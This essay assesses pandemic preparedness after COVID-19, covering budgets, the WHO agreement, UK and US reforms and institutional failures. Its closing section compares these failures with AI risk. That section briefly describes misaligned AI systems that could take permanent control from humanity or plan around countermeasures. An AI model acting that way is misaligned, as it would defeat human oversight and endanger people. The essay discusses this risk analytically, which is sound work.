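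Their main statistical evidence comes from American states. States that voted Democratic generally kept stay-at-home orders and school closures longer than Republican states, but the two groups had similar death rates by the time vaccines arrived. Republican states had higher death rates afterwards, when fewer of their people got vaccinated.

Critics reply that the virus struck New York and its neighbours in March 2020, before anyone had prepared, so the Democratic states' totals started high. Governors also tightened the rules when deaths were rising, so strict rules and high death rates go together even if the rules work. In a 2023 study of the states, Bollyky and colleagues found that mandates were associated with lower infection rates, but vaccination had the clearest link with lower death rates. After adjustment for age and existing illness, Arizona's COVID-19 death rate was about four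 times that of Hawaii, which had required travellers to quarantine from late March 2020. Most states could not control their borders in this way, so comparing them shows little about what early national action could achieve.

Good evidence supports Macedo and Lee's claim that governments neglected the costs of restrictions. Hallett, who thinks Britain should have locked down sooner, also found that ministers had not seriously examined what a lockdown would do to children, vulnerable people and the economy. Macedo and Lee's doubts about whether restrictions saved lives are more convincing for long closures in places where the virus was already widespread than for early action. Norway closed its schools in March 2020, reopened them to the youngest pupils on 27 April, and had slightly fewer deaths that year than its average for the previous three years.

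## What has become of pandemic preparedness since

Whatever their position on lockdowns, nearly all governments promised to prepare better for the next pandemic. In *Humanity Learned Almost Nothing From COVID-19* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger niplav argues that they have broken that promise. According to niplav, governments spent trillions during the emergency and announced big programmes for the future, then forgot about them just when preparing would have been cheap. The blogger adds in passing that people should not count on an early AI disaster to change minds either.

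Announcements are poor evidence of reform, because earlier epidemics also produced plans that governments never carried out. Better evidence of lasting reform includes a binding law or treaty already in force, funding that continues after the year of the announcement, and new capacity that people have used in a real outbreak or a realistic exercise.

### What happened to the promised money

niplav compares what governments promised with what they paid for three programmes. One is HERA, the European Union's health emergency authority. The essay lists four payments to HERA but adds up only three, so the total below is higher than niplav's.

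| Programme | Promised | Delivered | Share delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| US preparedness plan of 2022 | $88.2 billion over five years | $0.77 billion | 1 percent |
| HERA, 2022 to 2027 | €4.5 billion | €3.64 billion | 81 percent |
| Pandemic Fund | $3 billion | $3.1 billion | 103 percent |

The American plan needed Congress's approval and never got it. The $0.77 billion matches the rise in the CDC's budget for 2023 plus a small increase for hospitals. It leaves out about $365 million of new money that year for emergency vaccines, drugs and stockpiles, but includes CDC spending that had little to do with pandemics. Congress therefore added at most about $1.1 billion that year, although President Joe Biden had asked for almost $18 billion a year. The older programmes survived, and in 2023 Congress gave about $2.7 billion to the three main ones for emergency vaccines, drugs and stockpiles.

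One reader of the essay suggested judging such sums by multiplying the cost of a pandemic by the chance of one in any year. niplav values the health that Americans lost to COVID-19 at about $5 trillion. If a pandemic that bad has a 1 percent chance of starting in any year, the expected loss is $50 billion a year. Biden's plan would have been worth its cost if it had prevented about 35 percent of that loss. That is a demanding test, but the $5 trillion excludes lost output and harm to other countries.

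HERA has received most of its money, but the payments fell from €1.28 billion to €0.36 billion. Two more years at the latest rate would bring the total to about €4.4 billion, short of the €6 billion the European Commission originally announced. Some of this money buys lasting capacity. Under contracts from 2023, the EU pays manufacturers about €160 million a year to keep factories ready to make up to 325 million vaccine doses a year in an emergency. Castillo and colleagues had urged governments to pay for capacity in this way.

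The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, helps poorer countries pay for laboratories, disease surveillance and trained staff. Donors gave the fund what they had promised, but the amount was small compared with the need. In 2022 the WHO and the World Bank estimated that poorer countries needed another $10.5 billion a year from abroad.

A commenter on the essay pointed out that these figures do not show governments forgetting their plans, because donors had met one pledge, the EU still had two years to meet another, and Congress had never agreed to the third. The commenter wondered whether there had ever been much political support for preparing. Little support even in 2022, when memories were fresh, would arguably be a worse sign than forgetting. Another commenter objected that many improvements, such as removing legal barriers to challenge trials, cost almost nothing, so spending is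 an incomplete measure of what anyone learned.

### A treaty that no country can sign yet

The WHO's member states negotiated the Pandemic Agreement for three years and adopted it on 20 May 2025. In committee the day before, 124 countries voted for it, none voted against and 11 abstained, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. The agreement will bind only the countries that ratify it, and it gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccinations. No country can sign it yet, because negotiators must first finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them (WHO, May 2026).

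Under the annex, a country that finds a dangerous virus would quickly share samples and the genetic sequence, and companies that use them would provide vaccines, tests and drugs in return. The agreement already sets a target for participating manufacturers, which in a pandemic would offer the WHO 20 percent of their output as they produce it, at least half of it free and the rest at affordable prices.

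The country has to share first, and once a sequence is public, a company can design a vaccine without promising anything in return, as Moderna did in two days. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO because foreign companies were using them to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not expect to get. That dispute led to a separate agreement on flu viruses in 2011. COVAX's shortage of doses later gave poorer countries another reason to distrust informal promises.

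African countries therefore want binding contracts. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes their proposal for a "federated" system, in which samples and data would stay with countries or regions. A manufacturer would get access only after accepting a data agreement and signing a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. One objection is that companies may be able to get the sequences elsewhere. Pakistan's delegate replied that finding a sequence somewhere is different from having timely, lawful and traceable access to it.

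Without binding contracts, poorer countries may again have to wait for leftover doses. But every extra condition could slow laboratories in the first days of an outbreak. In January 2020, scientists could start work on tests and vaccines immediately because the virus's genome was free for anyone to use.

Negotiators missed their first deadline, the World Health Assembly of May 2026. The assembly extended it to May 2027, with the option of a special session in 2026 if they finished early, according to the WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026). *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover and whether to leave out flu. World leaders met at the United Nations on 25 September to review the lessons of COVID-19, a meeting announced in Global Issues'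 *Six years on from COVID-19, is the world ready* (2026). The General Assembly's declaration on pandemics called for the negotiations to be completed but could not require it.

The next round, in November, went better. Tovar da Silva Nunes, the Brazilian co-chair, reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Governments kept the target of May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. Anne-Claire Amprou, a French diplomat who co-chaired the last stage of the original talks, has warned that long negotiations lose the diplomats and health experts who were there from the start. Amprou would prefer a less ambitious text to none, according to Health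 Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026).

A more modest reform took effect in September 2025, when amendments to the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting outbreaks, came into force for the countries that accepted them. The amendments add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", than the one the WHO declared on 30 January 2020. This might have helped in 2020, when many governments did little until the WHO used the word "pandemic" six weeks later, although the word had no legal force. But the amendments include no penalty for governments that hide outbreaks, and the United States rejected them as a threat to its sovereignty.

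### American gains and reversals

The CDC has corrected some of the faults behind its first COVID-19 test. In CIDRAP's *The pandemic debate the US isn't having*, the centre's director, Michael Osterholm, credits the agency with inviting outside experts to examine its performance, admitting serious shortcomings, and reforming its laboratories and emergency response.

Testing went better when mpox arrived in 2022. The CDC had a working test from the start, and within about two months it shared the test with five commercial laboratory companies, which raised national capacity from 6,000 to 80,000 tests a week. The CDC was partly lucky, since it already had an authorised test for related viruses. Many doctors still found the test hard to order in the first weeks.

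Other American reforms have not lasted. In December 2022 Congress created a White House office to coordinate pandemic policy, and it opened the following summer. The second Trump administration left it with almost no staff in 2025. The CDC also lost more than 2,000 employees that year. Osterholm thinks the loss of experienced leaders and the disruption of research funding could leave the country less prepared than it was a few years ago.

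Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO on his first day back in office, and the withdrawal took effect in January 2026. He accused the WHO of mishandling the pandemic, refusing to reform and giving in to political pressure from its members. He also complained that China paid far less than the United States despite its larger population. The WHO's denial of airborne spread gives some support to the charge that it mishandled the pandemic. But Osterholm argues that international partnerships are critical for detecting new threats, and a country that leaves also loses its vote on reforms.

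The administration prefers to deal with other governments directly. Since late 2025 it has signed health agreements with Kenya and other African countries, and it has sought access to samples of new pathogens in these negotiations. Such deals may work with countries that depend on American aid, but they are unlikely to produce early warnings from China.

On 5 August 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., cancelled or wound down 22 federal projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. By Lalani and colleagues' count, the American government spent less than that on directly relevant mRNA research in the 35 years before the pandemic. Kennedy said that mRNA vaccines do not protect effectively against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu, and that viruses soon mutate to evade them. Jay Bhattacharya, head of the National Institutes of Health, said instead that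 the technology had failed to win the public's trust. The administration let a few late-stage projects finish.

Kennedy was right that protection against infection faded, but protection against severe illness lasted much longer. Mutation is a poor reason to abandon mRNA, because manufacturers can update an mRNA vaccine by changing its genetic sequence, while producing a new flu vaccine in chicken eggs takes about six months. Bhattacharya's concern about public distrust is a stronger reason, since a vaccine cannot protect people who refuse it. That justifies also funding alternatives for people who distrust mRNA, but not giving up the fastest method available before a replacement has been shown to work.

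The administration's own approach includes a $500 million programme to develop vaccines from whole killed viruses. It also includes limits on research that makes viruses more dangerous, because the administration blames such research for COVID-19. Other funders have replaced a little of the lost money. In May 2025 the health department cancelled an award to Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, and that December the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international vaccine fund, agreed to provide up to $54 million for the vaccine's final trial.

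### What Britain did with its inquiry

Osterholm wants Congress to set up a bipartisan commission like the one that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. Britain already has an independent inquiry with a long list of recommendations, which makes its government's actions easier to check. The table compares six of the ten recommendations from the inquiry's first report with the position a year later. The recommendations are from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations*, and the later position is from the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025).

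| What the inquiry recommended in July 2024 | The government's position in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| A single ministerial committee on major emergencies, under the prime minister or deputy | It has created a committee under another cabinet minister |
| An end to the system in which one department leads on each major emergency | It is keeping the system, with the Cabinet Office as co-leader |
| One emergency strategy for the whole United Kingdom | It thinks a single strategy would be unwieldy |
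| A UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years | It will hold one in autumn 2025 |
| Public reports within three months of each exercise | It may take up to 12 months |
| An independent body, set up by law, to check preparedness | It will use panels of outside experts instead |

Hallett had called the independent body the most important of the ten recommendations, as Markson (2025) notes in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. The government replied that auditors and a parliamentary committee already scrutinise its work, and that expert panels can add fresh ideas. A permanent body created by law might duplicate some of this, but a minister could not wind it up quietly, as they can a panel, because Parliament would have to decide publicly to abolish it.

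The government now tracks its progress on a public dashboard that marks each recommendation as open or closed, as the UK government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry implementation dashboard user guide* (2025) explains. The government can close a recommendation without following it. By July 2025, it had closed the recommendation on the ministerial committee, although the committee's chair was neither the prime minister nor the deputy. The government has also answered later reports. The most recent response, the Department of Health and Social Care's *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 4 report* (2026), addresses the report on vaccines.

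The promised exercise, Pegasus, was the largest pandemic exercise in British history. On three days between 18 September and 30 October 2025, thousands of people practised responding to an imaginary new enterovirus from a fictional island (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. Choosing one was a good sign because planning had focused mainly on flu for years.

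Britain rehearsed a flu pandemic in 2016, but by June 2020 it had completed only 8 of the 22 resulting recommendations. According to Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus 2025*, the government planned a further Pegasus session on recovery for the summer of 2026 and promised a full report that winter, more than a year after the autumn 2025 sessions.

Early findings contributed to a new strategy, which the government published in March 2026 to replace its 2011 flu strategy. The UK government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* lists larger stockpiles of testing chemicals, more protective equipment, and new services for mass testing and contact tracing. The £1 billion is about a tenth of what Britain wasted on protective equipment during the pandemic. Officials will also draft a law that could be used against many kinds of pathogen, but ministers will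 introduce it only if they need it. The government says the strategy is not "a plan for responding to a pandemic", and it does not set out who would do what.

The Faculty of Public Health (2026), a professional body, welcomed the strategy as an important step forward but asked for clearer governance and sustained support for the workforce. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee was harsher. In *Are we ready?* (2026), published on 16 November, it found that the government "appears complacent" and that the country is underprepared. The committee was also considering war and cyberattacks, so its criticism is not only about pandemic planning. But it also found that Britain's last antibiotic factory closed in 2025, which matters directly for a pandemic because patients with flu or COVID-19 often need antibiotics for bacterial infections that follow.

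### Vaccine factories, sewage and the 100-day goal

Some technical gains are substantial, and niplav acknowledges that scientists now know much more about making mRNA vaccines. Britain could not make them in 2020. Moderna has since opened a plant at Harwell in Oxfordshire, according to the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), and says it could produce up to 250 million doses a year there in a pandemic. The plant makes ordinary vaccines the rest of the time, which keeps its staff in practice. Moderna has also built a factory in Australia, and a WHO programme based in South Africa has been teaching mRNA methods to manufacturers in poorer countries.

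Sewage monitoring has also improved. Infected people shed many kinds of virus in their faeces, sometimes before they feel ill, so one sample from a treatment plant can cover a whole town without anyone taking a test. In 2022 scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage although no one there had reported paralysis, and officials offered extra vaccinations to children. England had ended its sewage monitoring for COVID-19 a few months earlier. Britain is now testing metagenomic methods, which read all the genetic material in a sample, so they can detect a virus that nobody was looking for. The CDC has run a national sewage monitoring network in the United States since 2020, but in 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting its annual budget from about $125 million to $25 million.

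Governments and vaccine developers also want to respond faster. In 2021 G7 leaders endorsed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have vaccines, tests and treatments ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. Britain authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. Researchers hope to save most of that time by designing prototype vaccines for each important virus family in advance and keeping trial sites and factories ready.

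Britain counts £606 million a year in research funding toward the mission, but this probably overstates what pandemics receive, because the institute that spends the money funds research on many kinds of illness. According to the UK government, a Cambridge team has developed the first vaccine designed entirely by AI, which should protect against many coronaviruses. If it works, people could have some protection before a new coronavirus appears. Nobody has yet met the 100-day goal with a new virus.

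### What recent outbreaks showed

The most encouraging comparison is between two outbreaks in Uganda. In 2022 the country had an outbreak of Sudan virus, which is related to the best-known Ebola virus but has no approved vaccine. Experimental doses arrived 79 days after the government declared the outbreak, when it was nearly over. Researchers learned from the delay and kept doses in the country. When the virus returned in January 2025, they began vaccinating patients' contacts in a trial four days after the declaration. With only 14 cases, the outbreak was too small to show whether the vaccine worked, and tracing and isolating contacts may have been enough to stop it.

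Vaccines were slow to reach Africa during the mpox emergency of 2024. The WHO declared the emergency on 14 August, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the worst-affected country, gave its first injections on 5 October. Americans had been receiving the same vaccine since 2022. Part of the delay was regulatory. The Congolese authorities approved the vaccine only in June 2024, and international agencies generally wait to buy until the WHO has given its approval, which came in September.

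The outbreaks of 2026 also tested preparedness unevenly. When passengers on a cruise ship in the South Atlantic caught Andes hantavirus, British officials tracked the outbreak on their new Biothreats Radar, which combines outbreak data for 14 departments and agencies. The system's use in a real emergency is better evidence of preparedness than its launch, although an outbreak on one ship puts little strain on a government.

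On 17 May the WHO declared an international emergency over Bundibugyo virus, another relative of Ebola, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Scientists had discovered the virus in 2007, but it still had no approved vaccine, and the declaration led to urgent calls for vaccine proposals. Companies can expect few sales from a vaccine against such a rare disease. Unless a government or charity pays for doses in advance, as funders did for Sudan virus, doctors are unlikely to have any when an outbreak begins.

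## Why some parts of the response worked and others did not

Doctors had no approved vaccine against Bundibugyo virus in 2026 because nobody had paid for one in advance. For COVID-19, governments bought several vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. The table compares twelve cases from the pandemic by who could try something, who could stop them, who bore the loss if they were wrong, how soon anyone could tell whether it had worked, and whether more money could make it happen faster.

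| Case | Who could try | Who could veto | Who paid for error | Was success measurable? | Could money buy speed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First American tests | The CDC alone | The FDA | The public | Within days | Partly | Slow |
| South Korean tests | Several companies | One regulator, which had promised speed | Companies and the public | Within days | Partly | Fast |
| Advice on masks and airborne spread | Every health agency, though most followed the WHO | The agencies' own experts | The public | Slowly and uncertainly | No | Wrong, then slow to change |
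| Challenge trials | Any team with a virus stock | Ethics committees and regulators | Volunteers and funders | Within weeks | Partly | Too late |
| Vaccine development | Dozens of companies | National regulators | Mostly governments | Within months | Yes | Fast |
| The RECOVERY drug trial | One team in about 175 hospitals | Ethics committees and regulators | Patients and public funders | Within 28 days per patient | A little | Fast |
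| American review of Pfizer's vaccine | The FDA alone | The FDA | People still waiting | Poorly | A little | Slower than Britain |
| Britain's delayed second doses | One government | Its advisers and regulator | Patients | Within two months | No | Worked |
| Half doses against COVID-19 | Any government or company | Regulators | Patients, and companies through lost sales | Within months | Yes | No large trial in time |
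| Volunteers' counts of tests and vaccine stocks | Anyone | Nobody | Volunteers and donors | Daily | Yes, in small sums | Worked, but began late |
| British protective equipment | Many suppliers | Government buyers | Taxpayers | Only after delivery | At very high prices | Mostly waste |
| COVAX | One shared pool | Exporting governments | Poor countries | Monthly | Only early on | Slow |

### What the fast successes had in common

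South Korea's tests, the vaccines and the volunteers' counts each came from several groups working separately, and people could soon see which attempts had worked. If each supplier had a 20 percent chance of spoiling its first batch of tests, a country with one supplier would have a 20 percent chance of being left without a test. With three independent suppliers, that chance would be 0.2³, or 0.8 percent.

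Trying more options only helps if someone can discard the bad ones. Phase 3 trials made this possible for vaccines. At first nobody screened antibody tests, and dozens of poor ones reached the market. Doctors learned less from thousands of small drug trials than from the single large RECOVERY trial. British officials had plenty of offers of protective equipment but often couldn't judge the goods until delivery, and they wasted about two-thirds of the money they spent on it.

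COVAX eventually had billions of dollars but still delivered vaccines slowly, because by then money could not move its orders ahead of earlier buyers' or get India's export ban lifted.

Britain's delay of second doses is an exception to this pattern, because a single committee and a single regulator decided for the whole country, on incomplete evidence, and were right. The committee's job may have helped. It advises on how to share a limited supply among the whole population, so it had to consider the people still waiting, whereas the FDA mainly judges a product on the data a company submits. In a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Wei Shen Lim also points out that the committee has no specified role in public messaging beyond being open about its work. Its members could therefore debate the schedule without having to persuade the public to accept it. But a single authority can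 also make a bad decision for the whole country, as Britain did when it stopped community testing in March 2020.

### Blame for harm done and harm allowed

Many critics of the FDA think its officials fear blame for approving a harmful drug more than for blocking a good one. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* adds that only the first error tends to correct itself. An agency can withdraw a harmful drug once people fall ill, but if it blocks a good one, nothing reveals the mistake. Doctors found the clots from AstraZeneca's vaccine because people were using it, but there was no similar evidence to show whether withholding half doses was a mistake, because nobody received them.

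In *Middlebrow science*, the economist Scott Sumner presumes that FDA officials are decent people in a bad system, and calls the trouble over vaccines "entirely predictable". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is less forgiving in *First it came for Wuhan*, where he writes that "blank-faced bureaucrats", such as the regulators who told the Seattle team to stop testing, frighten him more than conspiracy theorists do.

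Fear of blame fits well with the FDA's rejection of half doses of COVID-19 vaccine in January 2021. But in August 2022 the agency split mpox vaccine doses on similar evidence. Fear of blame could explain that decision too, because the mpox vaccine shortage had by then become a public embarrassment. The explanation is hard to test because it can fit opposite decisions.

In March 2020, just after weeks of criticism for holding up PCR tests, the FDA let companies sell antibody tests it had not reviewed, which is the error it supposedly fears most. Officials seem to respond to whichever criticism is loudest, which makes them inconsistent rather than always cautious. The episode also counts against Sumner's proposal to stop governments deciding which vaccines are acceptable.

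Former officials see a benefit in the caution. Krause (2024), who had defended the FDA's two-month rule, told Congress that American public health depends on trust in the officials who weigh benefits against risks, and that this trust had declined during the pandemic. If he is right, a visible mistake harms more than its immediate victims because it also reduces trust. Officials then have a good reason to give such mistakes more weight, but his argument doesn't establish how much more.

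### Knowing how to do the work

*Lessons from the Covid War* (2023) blames "the erosion of operational capabilities" in American government, meaning that agencies had lost the practised ability to carry out a plan. Philip Zelikow, a historian and former executive director of the 9/11 Commission, had spent two years preparing for a similar inquiry into COVID-19. Congress never created one, so Zelikow's Covid Crisis Group of 34 experts published the book instead. The group held 195 listening sessions with 274 people, according to American Scientist's *The COVID Commission That Never Was* (2024).

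Zelikow calls the American failure one of software rather than hardware. In The Nocturnists' *What We Learned from the COVID-19 Response with Philip Zelikow* (2023), he imagines a bystander at a heart attack who is handed a 500-page medical textbook and a check for $1,000 but still doesn't know what to do. American plans required officials to develop rapid tests but didn't explain how. Before the pandemic, federal officials rehearsed a flu outbreak in an exercise called Crimson Contagion, which assumed that 30 million doses of medicine were waiting in warehouses. Players only had to slow the virus until the medicine arrived, and testing hardly came up. The United States ranked first in the preparedness index that the Nuclear Threat Initiative helped produce, but the Initiative's Nathan Paxton notes that in 2021 the country scored only 25 out of 100 for exercising its outbreak plans.

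The agencies were also poorly suited to the task. In the Niskanen Center's *Lessons from the pandemic* (2022), Zelikow recounts that people he interviewed compared the CDC to a university, and universities are not designed to manage emergencies. Below the CDC were about 2,800 local health departments, each organised differently.

In *How America Lost the COVID-19 War*, Zelikow (2023) credits Operation Warp Speed's success to the way it bought vaccines and managed their manufacture and distribution. Much of the programme sat in the Defense Department, which had people who knew how to do this work. In NPR's *Group outlines lessons learned from COVID pandemic in new report*, Zelikow says the programme never ran a campaign to persuade Americans to get vaccinated. An essay in Fortune (2023) adds that the programme's leaders had a huge budget, political cover and authority over several agencies,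 and warns that the same approach may not work against another pathogen.

A lack of capacity explains much of the American testing failure. The CDC designed a test quickly but had no plan for mass-producing it. Zelikow thinks that, as a result, officials could not tell where the virus was spreading and locked down places it had barely reached, and people there had run out of patience by the deadliest winter. But in February 2020 many hospital laboratories had the staff and equipment to test patients and lacked only permission.

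Delayed second doses don't fit at all, because a regulator could allow them with a small change of wording.

Many of the people the group interviewed had taken part in the response, and may have found it easier to blame systems than their own choices. Practice did not guarantee good results. Zelikow praises Florida's agencies, which had experience with hurricanes, for how they distributed vaccines, but he also says that Spain, with a slightly older population, did 50 percent better than Florida on excess mortality. Paxton objects that the group relies too much on training experts and too little on involving the public. In San Antonio, civic leaders and businesses paid for a school testing programme that parents could choose to join, and it worked well.

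### Waiting for proof

Alexander (2020) argues in *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* that the pandemic was really hard to predict. On 20 February 2020, a group of people with excellent forecasting records gave only a 3 percent chance that the world would have more than 200,000 cases a month later, which it did. The American stock market had reached a record high eight days earlier. Alexander thinks the failure was that people treated an unproven danger as no danger.

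He illustrates this with a survey about cryonics, which is freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. Regular users of a forum on probability, many of whom had paid to be frozen, put the chance of success at 12 percent, while people with no interest in cryonics put it at 15 percent. The two groups disagreed about how much a small chance was worth.

The same reasoning gives a rule for precautions, which are worth taking when

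cost < probability of disaster × harm the precaution would prevent.

If a disaster has a 10 percent chance of happening, nine alarms in ten will be false, so a precaution is worth taking only if the losses it prevents when the disaster comes are more than ten times the losses it causes. Ordering tests from a second supplier easily meets this standard, but closing schools for a year may not.

Alexander's strongest example is masks. He first suspected that officials had lied, then found that the CDC had given the same advice against them for ten years. He blames a medical habit of dismissing any treatment not backed by good randomised trials. Doctors learned this habit from treatments that seemed sensible but killed people, and Alexander thinks it is defensible in normal times. He guessed that masks had perhaps an 80 percent chance of working, though later trials make that look high for cloth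 masks.

Nobody doubted that a national count of tests would be useful, so the habit of waiting for proof does not explain why the CDC stopped publishing one. Acting early can also go wrong, as it did when the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine on weak evidence. The rule above works only if officials also weigh any harm that the precaution might do.

Alexander's explanation in *WebMD, And The Tragedy Of Legible Expertise* focuses more on incentives. A legible expert is someone strangers can recognise as an expert, usually by a title. A blogger such as Zvi Mowshowitz only has to be right, while the director of the CDC also has to keep the job. Alexander imagines a director who plays down airborne spread because a senator wants to protect local industries.

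Officials seem to have believed what they said about masks and airborne spread. Anthony Fauci's private email about masks matched his public advice, and historians have traced the mistake about aerosols to research from decades before the pandemic. Zelikow also calls that mistake a scientific failure. But in *Journalism and Legible Expertise*, Alexander suggests that some experts keep useful opinions from reporters because they don't know whom to trust. He also admits that selection bias may explain his impression that bloggers beat the experts, and that the authorities ordered people to stay at home only two weeks after his own careful household began doing so.

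### Ordinary mistakes under pressure

Some failures may have no deeper explanation than that tired people with poor information make mistakes. These mistakes look obvious once everyone knows what happened. Zelikow quotes the 9/11 Commission's warning that "hindsight blinds", because knowing what happened makes it harder to see what else could have happened.

A lack of time helps explain the failure of the CDC's first test kit, which a small laboratory made in a hurry. It doesn't explain England's response to its second wave, because ministers had ample warning and still rejected the short lockdown their advisers had proposed. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that a short lockdown in September could have shortened the one that began on 5 November, and might conceivably have avoided it. A lack of capacity or proof doesn't explain the decision either. Incentives may explain it, since a lockdown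 would have brought complaints within hours, while the deaths it prevented would have been weeks away.

### How well Yudkowsky's causes fit

Yudkowsky's first cause of inadequacy is that decision-makers gain nothing from the better outcome. It applies to both the lack of half-dose trials and the FDA's slow review. Buyers of antibody tests, like the used-car buyers in his example, could not tell good products from bad. British officials had the same trouble with suppliers of protective equipment.

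COVAX looks like an inadequate equilibrium, but it differs from the Craigslist example. Craigslist's users would move to a better site if everyone else did, whereas a rich country could gain by signing its own vaccine contract even if every other country stayed in the pool. An agreement to buy together would therefore have needed enforcement. It is also unclear whether rich countries lost by buying alone, and the worst losses fell on countries that could not afford to do so.

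Several failures fit none of the three causes. Nobody had an incentive to contaminate a test kit. Any expert could read the figures on falling particles that William Wells published in 1934. The CDC could have copied test counts from state websites without persuading anyone or waiting for others to act. These were failures of skill, attention or management, and better incentives might not have prevented them.

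### What a list of chosen cases can support

Five features with two values each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, far more than the twelve cases in the table, so many different patterns would fit. The cases are also not independent, because the FDA was involved in several of them and most come from the United States and Britain. Anyone filling in such a table also knows how each case turned out. If Britain's delay of second doses had gone badly, its advisers might now serve as an example of the harm a committee can do when nobody can overrule it.

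Zelikow distrusts treating the pandemic as a set of pretend clinical trials, and prefers to reconstruct what people knew and which tools they thought they had. This guards against hindsight, but the historian still chooses which decisions to reconstruct. A few well-documented cases can refute a sweeping claim. Britain's dosing decision shows that health officials sometimes take bold risks on incomplete evidence, and the vaccines show that governments can fund products before knowing whether they will work. Such cases cannot show how often institutions miss a good option, because critics and admirers both remember the striking ones.

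A fairer estimate would start from a list written before the results were known, so that nobody could pick items because they had gone wrong. Britain's 2016 flu exercise produced such a list, and by June 2020 the government had completed little more than a third of it. However, the list covers only one country's planning for one disease.

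## Whether a poor pandemic response predicts a poor response to AI risk

Even a fair count of how often institutions failed in the pandemic is evidence about how they will deal with AI only to the extent that the two problems are alike. Many AI researchers worry that companies will build systems far more capable than people before anyone knows how to make such systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. They call this technical problem alignment, and a system that pursues other goals misaligned. In the worst case, a misaligned system could wipe out humanity or permanently take control from it. Societies could handle the risk well by solving alignment in time, or by holding back dangerous systems until someone has solved it.

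### The "easy mode" argument

The pessimistic argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. COVID-19 was an easier problem than AI risk. Pandemics are familiar, experts had long predicted another, and no industry profited from the spread of the virus.
2. Most societies handled COVID-19 badly, although better options were within reach.
3. A society that handles an easier problem badly will probably do worse at a harder one of the same kind.
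4. So most societies will probably handle AI risk worse than they handled COVID-19.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, made this argument, calling the coronavirus "x-risk on easy mode", where x-risk means existential risk. Respected people had warned of a pandemic for decades. Bill Gates, for example, said in a 2015 talk that if anything killed more than 10 million people in the next few decades, it would most likely be a highly infectious virus, as The Jerusalem Post's *The vision of Bill Gates* recalls. People could understand the danger and watch it grow for months, preparation was cheap, and some places stopped the virus with travel bans, contact tracing and handmade masks, but most of the world failed. Branwen wrote that a worst-case AI disaster "would be hard for every reason that corona was easy" and concluded that institutions would be too slow for any AI transition that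 took less than several decades.

Branwen also thinks experts reassure the public about AI in the same tone authorities used about the virus between January and March 2020. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Branwen's essay on the language model GPT-3, describes this tone as calm, respectable and free of numerical predictions that could prove wrong. A calm tone is poor evidence that experts are wrong. The lack of checkable predictions is a fairer complaint. Branwen was right to expect that companies would get much more capable models by making them larger.

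The passage makes COVID-19 sound easier to handle than it was. Trials have not shown that cloth masks do much, travel bans worked best for countries that could seal their borders, and the virus spread through people who felt well. Many people struggled to understand exponential growth. One participant in these debates, who had helped make an educational game about epidemics, reported that some policymakers understood how infections grow only after playing it, a year into the pandemic. The comparison with AI is also less one-sided than "easy mode" suggests.

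| | COVID-19 | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Precedents | Flu pandemics, SARS and MERS | No earlier technology that could outwit people |
| Speed | Infections doubled every three or four days | Unknown, perhaps years of visible change |
| Who gains from the source of danger | Almost nobody | The companies and countries that build it |
| Resistance to countermeasures | Mutation | A capable system might plan around them |
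| Chance to stop it at the source | Very small once it had spread | Better, while few companies can build the leading systems |
| Cost of a serious mistake | Millions of deaths, with chances to do better later | Possibly permanent |

COVID-19 was easier to handle than AI risk on most of these counts, including the last and most important. But governments can regulate the companies that develop AI, an option they don't have with a virus. COVID-19 also never threatened the survival of any state, so governments may take AI more seriously if they come to see it as a danger to themselves.

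### Krakovna on a slow takeoff

How much time institutions will have to respond depends on the speed of takeoff, AI researchers' term for the period in which AI transforms the world. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow takeoff would mean extremely fast growth, since doubling in four years requires about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent in recent decades.

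A slow AI takeoff may be safer because people could learn from weaker systems, notice warning signs and agree that there is a problem before the most dangerous systems arrive. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, argued in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020) that the world had the same three advantages before COVID-19 and mostly wasted them.

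Governments had learned from SARS, but they did not adapt those lessons to a virus that spread without symptoms. More general AI may likewise have properties that defeat the precautions developed for earlier systems. Western countries also had at least a month of warning from China, but most did not use it to buy protective equipment or build up testing. Krakovna considers this a bad sign for AI because a virus is a much more tangible danger than AI.

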